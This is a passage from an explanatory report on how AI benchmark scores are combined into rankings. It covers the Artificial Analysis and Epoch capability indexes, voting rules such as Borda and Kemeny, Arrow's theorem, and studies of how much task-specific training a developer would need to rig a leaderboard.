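Only the knowledge component, which makes up 30% of the index, is clearly about engineering. Nine of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science also come from engineering, and they add 1.3 percentage points if that benchmark supplies half of the science component. About 31% of the index is then specific to engineering. For a software engineer, the share is about 46%, because coding would also count.

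The rest mostly reuses general scores under new descriptions. HLE-Diamond is used to represent derivations and sizing calculations in the Engineering Index, statutory interpretation in the Legal Index and clinical reasoning in the Healthcare & Medical Index. AA-Briefcase is used to represent engineering deliverables, although its four scenarios are business problems. Nothing in the Engineering Index requires a model to size a relief valve, read a drawing or apply a particular edition of a standard.

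The knowledge component may not be very precise either. If AA-Omniscience divides its questions evenly among its 42 topics, and civil, electrical and mechanical engineering are one topic each, the three together have about 214 questions. The margin of error on their score would be up to seven points either way, or two points on the Engineering Index.

The Engineering Index gives no weight to non-hallucination, which counts for 15% of the finance and legal indexes. A model that makes up a yield strength therefore scores the same as one that declines to give one. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance in engineering, because a calculation that an engineer does twice a year may be the one that keeps a vessel from bursting. An engineering firm could reasonably use the index to draw up a shortlist, but it would still need to test the models on its own problems.

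### Stability and confidence in the Decision Index

Another Artificial Analysis index, the *Decision Index v2.1*, does score robustness. It is mainly for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each, for example to route a customer's complaint to the right team. Its AA-Symmetry benchmark, which has 15% of the weight, moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the decision stays the same.

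A question scores 0 if the preferred option changes. Otherwise, the score depends on how much its probability p moves. With K options, the evaluator first rescales p so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1:

p above chance = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

score = 1 − (highest value − lowest value)

With four options, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.85 for the same answer become 0.60 and 0.80, so the question scores 0.80. Model E, which always made the same mistake on the Doppler shift, would get a perfect score under this formula. The other 85% of the weight goes to benchmarks that score correctness.

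Those benchmarks also reward calibration, which HELM Lite dropped. If p is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Decision Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. A wrong answer at 50% confidence scores 37.5. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 74.5 if it reports 70% confidence on every answer, but 70 if it always claims certainty. Because the score for each answer already includes calibration, no one has to choose a separate weight for it.

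### Cost and time beside the score

The main index leaves out efficiency. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has instead published the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task next to each score. It listed these results for version 4.1.

| Model | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 55 | $0.99 |
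| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max | 44 | $0.04 |

Opus 4.8 scored one point more than GPT-5.5 and cost 80% more. Time per task ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping cost and time separate from the score avoids the need for exchange rates like the Dynascore's.

Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost per task by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, so evaluations with more tasks count for more. In version 5.0.1, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond supply 4,000 of the 5,156 tasks but only 25% of the score. Their tasks are single questions, which usually cost far less than a long project. A firm that wants an agent for work like AA-Briefcase could therefore pay much more per task than the published average. For the Decision Index, Artificial Analysis avoids this mismatch by averaging costs with the same weights as the scores.

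### What a new version does to old scores

Between June and October, Artificial Analysis added or upgraded all nine of the benchmarks in version 5.0.1 of its index. It has to make such changes because models improve quickly. It removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the leading models' scores had become too similar. A benchmark with such similar scores has almost no effective weight, even though its stated weight is unchanged.

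A new version can lower a score even if the model stays the same. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and the hard subset leaves out the 30 that each of seven leading models solved in all five attempts. A model that always solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set but 50% on the hard subset, which lowers its index score by 2.1 points. The same change widens the gaps between models. A second model that solves the same 30 and 28 of the other 40 leads the first by 11 percentage points on the full set and by 20 on the hard subset.

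A change in weights can erase a model's lead. GDPval-AA made up 20% of the index in June, 10% in September and none of it from October. A model that beat a rival by 20 points on that benchmark's scaled score, and matched it on everything else, would have led by 4 index points in June, 2 in September and 0 from October. Artificial Analysis has also changed the models it uses as judges. In September it raised the time limit for scientific code from 60 seconds to 300, so some slow programs that used to fail now pass.

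Readers can compare models within one version of the index, but the difference between a June score and a November score reflects both progress and changes in the test. Tracking progress over a year requires a fixed set of benchmarks or a method that estimates how hard each new benchmark is.

### Testing other weights

Changing the weights changed the winner in the invented scorecard, but two benchmarks from 2026 show that real rankings can be more stable. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tests 27 model configurations on 220 work tasks. Of these, 100 cover single skills, 60 cover workflows that combine skills, and 60 are business scenarios in finance, industry, health care and public administration. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement and triggers none of ten listed risks, such as an invented source. The main score weights the three groups at 20%, 60% and 20%. Sun compared the resulting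 ranking with four others.

| Weights (skills / workflows / scenarios) | Rank correlation with main ranking | Models shared by the two top tens |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equal (45 / 27 / 27) | 0.936 | 8 |
| Every group equal (33 / 33 / 33) | 0.976 | 9 |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 0.984 | 9 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 0.963 | 9 |

Kimi K3 came first every time. It was best on workflows and close to the best on the other groups. GLM-5.2 did better on the business scenarios, by 28.3% to 26.7%, but if the other groups shared the remaining weight equally, these scenarios would need more than 87% of the total for GLM-5.2 to overtake Kimi K3.

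The weights mattered more further down the table. Counting every task equally lifts Gemini 3.5 Flash from 20th to joint 13th and Qwen3.7-Plus from 16th to joint 8th. Moves of this size can occur even when the correlation is above 0.9. Sun ran each configuration only once, so many of the small gaps in the middle of the table could also be due to chance.

In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven models ran a simulated online clothing shop. The score gives 70% to growth in the shop's assets, 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity, the share of working periods that the agent attended. The researchers also recalculated the models' scores with more weight on reliability, and then with business results alone. Readers can do the same for the human experts who ran the shop, using the published component scores.

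| Operator | Business only | 70 / 20 / 10 | 50 / 40 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

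Among the models, the only change in order is that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places when reliability has a weight of 40%. The order is stable partly because all seven models took part in every period and scored 1.000 on continuity, so its 10% weight adds the same 0.1 to each model's score.

The comparison with people depends much more on the scoring choices. The experts score higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the chosen weights but lower on business results alone. The choice of attempts matters even more. The researchers replaced three of the experts' 33 results with later attempts, two of them after coaching. Using the earliest completed attempt for every expert result lowers the experts' average from 0.708 to 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Opus 4.8.

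Both tests vary the weights of components on which the same models tend to do well, and neither adds cost as a component. A StoreBench run cost about $31 with Claude Fable 5 and about $1 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so even a modest weight on cost could reverse their order. Changing the weights tests only the dimensions already in the index, so a ranking that stays stable may still change substantially if the evaluator adds one that was left out.

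### Estimating one ability per model

If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, an evaluator can treat each benchmark as a measurement of the same underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

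Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation. Each model has a capability C, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores.

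WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying this by the slopes gives 0.368 and 0.966, so the model should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and 24%.

The slopes also act as weights. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML, which suggests an ECI of 150, but 48% on ARC-AGI, which suggests 145. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate is about 145.6. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because a given change in ability moves the ARC-AGI score more, which makes that score better evidence. The weighting comes from this difference in slope, not from a judgment that ARC-AGI tests something more valuable, and a firm that cares about the kind of work in WeirdML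 would want the opposite weighting.

The equation depends only on differences between C and D, so the numbers themselves are arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

### Models that took different tests

Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but includes 1,324 scores, or 19% of the possible total. A plain average of the available scores would favour models whose developers chose easy tests.

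The ECI uses the observed scores without filling in missing ones. As a hypothetical example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 130 and 150.

| Capability | Expected score, easier benchmark | Expected score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |

If one model's only score is 73% on the easier benchmark and another's only score is 27% on the harder one, both get an estimate of 140. We can compare them because other models have taken both tests, and their scores show how much harder the second one is. Without such overlap, direct or through other benchmarks, we could not place the two models on one scale.

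Scores close to 0% or 100% are poor measures of ability, because models of very different ability can get them. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and similar limits. It also publishes a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. On Epoch's list of leading models, o3 has an ECI of 147.1 with a range of 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. The ranges overlap, so o3 was only probably ahead.

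Missing scores can still bias the result if they are missing for a reason, such as when a developer publishes scores only for the benchmarks on which its model did well. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not the model did well. Epoch AI can't correct for a developer that trained its model specifically for well-known benchmarks.

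### Values in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Gemini 4 Argon had 166 in October. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the slope of WeirdML, Claude's expected score would be 58% and Gemini's 42%. With the slope of ARC-AGI, the expected scores would be 70% and 30%. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight-point difference is roughly seven months of progress.

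A model's ECI can change after its release. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. By 23 October, it was 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Small shifts are normal because every new score enters a joint estimate for all models, but this shift was as large as the lead Lee had reported.

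Lee's figures also show that differences between fields can be lost in an overall score. Epoch calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering from subsets of the benchmarks. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, so a team that needed a model for programming would have had reason to prefer it despite its lower overall score.

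### How much one factor explains

Ho and colleagues chose one number for simplicity, and don't believe that a single ability accounts for everything. If it did, the equation would predict every score apart from noise. In their data, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors had a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

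Principal components analysis, which the COMPASS team used on three code metrics, gives a lower figure. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation across benchmarks. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it amounts to general ability. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored higher on it if they were better at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

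This analysis needs a full table, so missing scores were estimated from the five most similar models. That probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The two percentages also measure different things, because an ECI prediction uses a fitted curve for each benchmark rather than one straight line through all of them.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks support the same conclusion. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The ECI's correlations with these benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. That median is high partly because the index includes the benchmarks.

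As in HELM, a wide range of models can raise these correlations. One benchmark in Epoch's comparison has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Much of the apparent agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from general progress.

Better evidence comes from testing whether an index predicts something outside it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimate, which combines benchmarks, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for the science test GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across 18 single benchmarks.

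Researchers disagree about how many abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found a single general factor while the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Even a dominant factor has two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Models may have one ability that improves everything, which Epoch calls the "deep" explanation, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, which Epoch calls the "contingent" one.

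The difference matters for engineering tasks that no developer has trained for, such as checking the drainage of an old railway embankment. A high ECI is a good sign for such a task if one ability underlies all the scores, but a much weaker one if developers have to train each skill separately. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become equally strong at mathematics.

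### Cost, explanations and real work

The ECI does not include price or speed. Two models with the same ECI score could differ in cost as much as Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose costs per task differed by a factor of about 80. Adding low cost as a 42nd benchmark would not help, because the method assumes that a more capable model scores higher on every benchmark. More capable models often cost more, so low cost would fit the method as a very poor measure of ability and have little influence on the index. It is better to plot cost on a separate axis, as on a Pareto frontier.

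Explanation quality, by contrast, is missing because benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified check the final answer or the behaviour of the code, not the reasons a model gives. Head-to-head comparisons of explanations would also be hard to fit into the ECI, which accepts only scores between 0 and 1 and excludes benchmarks with Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis avoids that restriction with its formula for AA-Briefcase.

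A high index value also does not guarantee work that an employer would accept. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

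## Ranking models by voting rules

Voting rules need only the order of the models on each metric, whereas both composite indexes need scores on a common scale. Each metric acts as a voter, its ballot lists the models from best to worst, and the rule combines the ballots into one ranking. The invented scorecard gives five ballots.

| Dimension | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | C | B |
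| Robustness | B | C | A |
| Efficiency | C | B | A |
| Explanation quality | A | B | C |
| Domain fit | C | A | B |

### Borda, pairwise majority and Kemeny

The Borda count gives a model one point for each model ranked below it on each ballot. With three models, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. C gets 6 points in total, A gets 5 and B gets 4.

This is mean win rate on a different scale, because a model's points on a ballot are the number of models it beats. With S ballots, M models and no ties,

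mean win rate = Borda points / (S × (M − 1))

C's 6 points become 6/10, or 0.60. The divisor is the same for every model, so the two rules always rank the models in the same order. Both also have the weakness that adding model D, which is worse than A on every dimension, puts A ahead of C.

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks one above the other if it is higher on more ballots. C beats A by three dimensions to two (robustness, efficiency and domain fit). C also beats B by three to two (correctness, efficiency and domain fit), and A beats B by the same margin, so the ranking is C, A, B. Adding model D cannot change these results, because each comparison uses only the positions of the two models being compared. C also beats D by three to two, so it stays first. Voting theorists call a model that beats every other model in pairwise comparisons a Condorcet winner.

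The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots, where each pair of models that a ballot puts in the opposite order counts as one disagreement. The ranking C, A, B has six disagreements, two for each pair of models, while A, C, B has seven. With D in last place, the totals are nine and ten, so C still leads. If pairwise majority produces a complete ranking without ties, the Kemeny consensus is that ranking.

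The Kemeny consensus is hard to compute for long lists because 20 models can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways and no known method is fast in every case. Researchers often approximate it instead.

Single questions can also be voters, as in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026). If each model answers each question once, the Borda count reproduces the accuracy ranking. Tied models each get the points for their average place, so with M models, a right answer earns M/2 more points than a wrong one, however many models got the question right. The two rankings can differ only when models answer each question several times.

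### Re-ranking published leaderboards

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the mean with the Kemeny consensus, which they approximated with the Borda count. They re-ranked the public leaderboards for GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test English language understanding, and XTREME, which covers many languages.

| Leaderboard | Systems | Systems in both top tens | Kendall correlation with the mean |
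|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 8 | 0.92 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 9 | 0.91 |
| XTREME | 15 | 9 | 0.82 |

The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A value of 0.92 means the two rules disagree on 4% of pairs, and 0.82 means 9%. Both rules produced the same winner on each of the three leaderboards. The largest change near the top was on XTREME, where one system fell from third to sixth.

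The choice of rule mattered far more when each test item was treated as a voter. Colombo and colleagues compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count on nine data sets of scores for machine-written summaries, image captions, dialogue and translations. One version pooled all the ballots at once. The other, a two-step count, ranked the systems on each metric and then combined those rankings. In eight of the nine data sets, each of the three methods ranked a different system first. The correlation between the mean and the two-step count ranged from 0.01 to 0.52.

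Picking a different winner does not show that a method is more accurate, so the researchers also simulated 20 systems whose true order they knew and reversed that order on some of the 20 tasks. The mean put more than three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order after two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were, while the two-step count did so after ten or eleven. But the reversed tasks also had a wider spread of scores than the others, which gave them more effective weight in the mean. The test is therefore good evidence that using ranks protects against a metric with an unusually large scale, but weaker evidence that it protects against bad tasks in general.

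*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared eight voting rules with the mean on GLUE (30 systems), SuperGLUE (22 systems) and the video-and-language benchmark VALUE (7 systems). By the paper's count, two rules gave a different winner from the mean on GLUE, seven on SuperGLUE and three on VALUE. The seven on SuperGLUE include rules that gave a tie for first place and one that found no winner.

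Several of these changes favoured the human baseline. On GLUE, it rose from 15th to second under plurality, which counts only first places, because people were best at a few tasks and weak on others. On VALUE, people had scores for only six of the 11 tasks. Rules based on pairwise majority could still rank the human baseline, because they compare two systems only on the tasks both have scores for, and they ranked it first.

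The researchers also measured how often adding a new system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems, added the rest one at a time and counted the additions that changed the order. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Rule | How it ranks a system | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE | Tied systems on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | By average score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
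| Borda | By number of systems below it on all ballots | 7.96 | 5.38 | 0 |
| Plurality | By number of first places | 5.26 | 1.98 | 25 |
| Minimax | By its worst defeat against any rival | 2.94 | 1.14 | 21 |
| Copeland | By rivals it beats by majority, minus those that beat it | 2.76 | 0.90 | 6 |

Each run on GLUE had 28 additions, and more than a quarter of them changed the Borda ranking. The Copeland ranking changed much less often. The plurality and minimax rankings were stable partly because those rules left most of the 30 systems tied, so there was little order to change.

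Rofin and colleagues also report low Kendall correlations between the mean and the Borda count, 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE figure contradicts their other results, in which the two rules agreed on which systems were in the top three, top five, bottom seven and bottom five. Given that agreement, the rules can order at most 60 of the 231 pairs of systems differently, so the correlation must be at least 0.48. The value of 0.91 that Colombo and colleagues found on a similar list is much more plausible.

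### Votes are weights too

Voting rules don't require choosing a scale, but they still require choosing weights. In a further test, Rofin and colleagues scored seven small models on performance, energy and time use, and social bias. Each task had four efficiency metrics, so efficiency had the most votes, and two compact models, DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT, did best. With weights of 40/30/30 for performance, efficiency and fairness, DistilBERT came first. When the researchers combined the rankings within each dimension before applying those weights, ALBERT came first.

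The choice of task weights can largely determine which system wins. For each system, the researchers calculated whether any set of weights would let it match or beat every rival by majority. On SuperGLUE, such weights exist for 10 of the 22 systems. Google's T5, for instance, wins if two reading tasks each get half the weight. The other 12 systems cannot win under any weights, which is a good reason to drop them from a shortlist.

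### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority is also flawed, because its results can form a cycle that no ranking can match. Suppose model B scored 86 for correctness instead of 80, and so overtook C on that dimension. C would still beat A and A would still beat B, but B would now beat C, all by three dimensions to two. The Borda count would tie the models at 5 points each, and three rankings would tie for the Kemeny consensus. The arithmetic mean would put B first, with 76.2 against 76 for C.

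The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some problem of this kind is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions one might expect a fair rule to meet. The table restates them for benchmarks.

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of ballots | Pairwise majority, if the evaluator uses it only when there is no cycle |
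| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric puts X above Y, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides | Ranking by accuracy alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two | Borda count |

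Under the theorem, no rule that works from rankings can meet all five conditions when there are three or more models and two or more metrics.

Failures of this kind occur in real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models form a cycle when compared on three metrics.

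| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length of answer in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, they also found that adding a model could change the order of the others. On world history, for example, they ranked 15 models by average place and then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind two models it had led.

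The cycle in formal logic should not worry anyone choosing a model. The right answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so differences on the third metric come down to about one stray character. Yet the voting rule gives that metric the same weight as accuracy, where GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 25 points. Removing the metric would make more sense than looking for a better voting rule.

### What the theorem leaves open

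Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use scores on a shared scale. On the invented scorecard, the arithmetic mean puts C ahead of A by 76 to 70 whether or not D is on the list. But someone has to choose the scale, because setting it by min-max rescaling would make the result depend on the other models again.

Arrow left scores out because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen instead concluded from the theorem that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective decisions. Sen's view suits benchmarks particularly well because a firm's metrics are not separate people with competing claims. The firm can decide how many seconds of delay one point of correctness is worth, even if the decision is hard.

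Some of the conditions also matter less for metrics than for citizens. A firm treats nobody unfairly if it ranks models by correctness and uses the other metrics only to break ties, whereas letting one citizen decide an election would be undemocratic.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is debatable even in elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gerry Mackie's objection that the condition excludes relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare George W. Bush with Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot.

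Similarly, when models are ranked on a benchmark, the Borda count in effect gauges the distance between two models by the number of models between them, which is a poor measure. Model D lies between A and C on correctness, so A's lead there might seem large. But with D on the list, A's 7-point lead over C on correctness and C's 55-point lead over A on efficiency both count as two places. An evaluator who has the actual scores does not need such a rough substitute.

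### When the rankings fit along one line

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible set of ballots, but a benchmark produces only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues therefore asked whether real metrics rank models in patterns that rule out cycles. The best known of these patterns is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged along one line, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower in either direction from it.

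In the subject "human aging", for example, one GPT-4 version ranks first on accuracy and last on time and length. GPT-3.5 ranks first on time and last on accuracy. The other GPT-4 version ranks first on length and second on accuracy and time, so it belongs in the middle of the line. It beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always gives a ranking if the ballots are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. With three models, the ballots are single-peaked whenever some model is never ranked last, since that model can go in the middle of the order that defines the peaks.

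The invented scorecard is not single-peaked because each of its models is last on at least one dimension. Pairwise majority still ranks them C, A, B, so single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for a ranking.

The researchers tested how often the pattern holds by pairing each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of three to six HELM metrics. The ballots were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 pairs (41%). The share was 99% when every metric measured accuracy and 33% when at least one measured time or length. The next table gives results for single subjects with three metrics at a time.

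| Metrics | Ballots single-peaked | Pairwise majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first two rows are less encouraging than they look, because HELM's accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer and so rank the models almost identically. Two of them can outvote any efficiency metric, which makes the result close to a ranking by accuracy alone. The last row is the most relevant to a benchmark with several distinct dimensions, and there majority voting failed to give a ranking about one time in five. Most of the model sets also had only three to five members, and the patterns were rarer in larger sets.

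When pairwise majority doesn't give a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If none exists, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it and choose from that group by the firm's priorities. They tried this on 80 data sets from OpenML, a collection of conventional machine-learning tasks. Pairwise majority gave a full ranking on 40 and a clear winner on another 21, and the method ruled out some models on 18 of the remaining 19. A firm that has to buy one model usually needs only a winner or a shortlist.

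### Training for particular tasks

A developer can also climb a leaderboard by training a model on some of the leaderboard's tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks this would take under different rules. They assume that the training puts the developer's model first on every chosen task and changes no other scores. In the calculations, they set the model's score on each chosen task to 100%.

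For rules based on rankings, this problem is the same as shift bribery, a known problem in election theory in which someone pays voters to move a candidate up their ballots. The researchers use this link to prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty offers little practical protection, since standard software found exact answers for both leaderboards in the study.

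The two leaderboards were HELM's for MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and one for BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to train on to come first.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

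Mean win rate is much harder to rig than the mean, as an invented example shows. On 24 tasks, the leader averages 76% and a rival scores 50% on every task. Training the rival on a task raises its score there to 100%, which adds 50 points to its total. It needs 24 × 26 = 624 points to match the leader's total, so training on 13 tasks is enough to overtake it. The size of each gain helps the rival, because the leader, which was not trained on the tasks, scores far below 100% on all of them.

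Now suppose that the leader beats 95% of all models on the average task, while the rival beats 50%. Under mean win rate, coming first on a task still adds 50 points to the rival's total, whether it wins narrowly or with a perfect score. The gap is 24 × 45 = 1,080 points, so the rival has to train on 22 tasks to close it.

Developers of strong models have more reason to cheat than the developer of the median model, so a more useful measure is the share of models that could come first by training on at most five tasks. On MMLU, this share is 14% under the mean, 9% under the median, and 5% under both mean win rate and pairwise majority. Since the comparison covers 22 models, 5% is one model, which must be the current leader because it needs no extra training. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share is lowest under pairwise majority, at 0.33%, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and about 1% under the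 mean and the median.

The study assumes manipulation works better than it might in practice, since training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and can harm performance elsewhere. It also omits the other way to manipulate mean win rate, entering extra models. Pairwise majority is much less vulnerable to this because a new entrant cannot reverse the result between two existing models. Pairwise majority can still produce a cycle, but both leaderboards had a Condorcet winner. If a leaderboard has to use ranks, pairwise majority therefore looks better than mean win rate.

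Gordienko and colleagues present resistance to rigging as another consideration in HELM's move from mean win rate to mean scores. Keeping the questions private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode, protects against rigging more directly and works with any rule.

### What ranks protect and what they lose

Using ranks prevents arbitrary choices of scale from affecting the result. On the scorecard, changing the price that scores zero changed the winner under the arithmetic mean. That change does not affect the order of the models on cost, so C wins every time under both the Borda count and pairwise majority. Ranks also let an evaluator include a metric without meaningful units, such as a reviewer's order of preference.

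Like mean win rate, voting rules use only ranks, so they ignore the size of every lead. In COMPASS, o4-mini-high beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on correctness and efficiency but was last of the three models on code quality, where Gemini was first. The Borda count therefore ties the two at 4 points each. Pairwise majority puts o4-mini-high first by two metrics to one, and would do so however low its code quality score was.

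A low score doesn't disqualify a model either. C wins the scorecard with 50 for explanation quality, and it would still win with 5. A firm that needs a minimum standard should remove the models that miss it before counting votes.

When models are ranked, a lead caused only by measurement error can also count as a full vote. On MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly redrew the questions at random and recalculated accuracy, time and length. Where the original ballots had produced a majority ranking, the winner still beat every rival in 87% of the new samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. An evaluator can reduce the problem by treating very small leads as ties.

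On the scorecard, C has a majority over A only because it leads by 2 points on domain fit. If the firm counts leads of less than 3 points as ties, A and C draw with two dimensions each, and both still beat B. The firm then needs something other than the ballots to decide whether A's leads of 7 points on correctness and 30 on explanations are worth more than C's leads of 10 on robustness and 55 on efficiency.

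## Why research groups get different scores for the same model

Two groups that test the same model on the same benchmark often get different scores. This happened repeatedly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 got five solved examples in its prompt and answered each question directly. Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question several times and gave the majority answer, unless its attempts disagreed too much. Under GPT-4's method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

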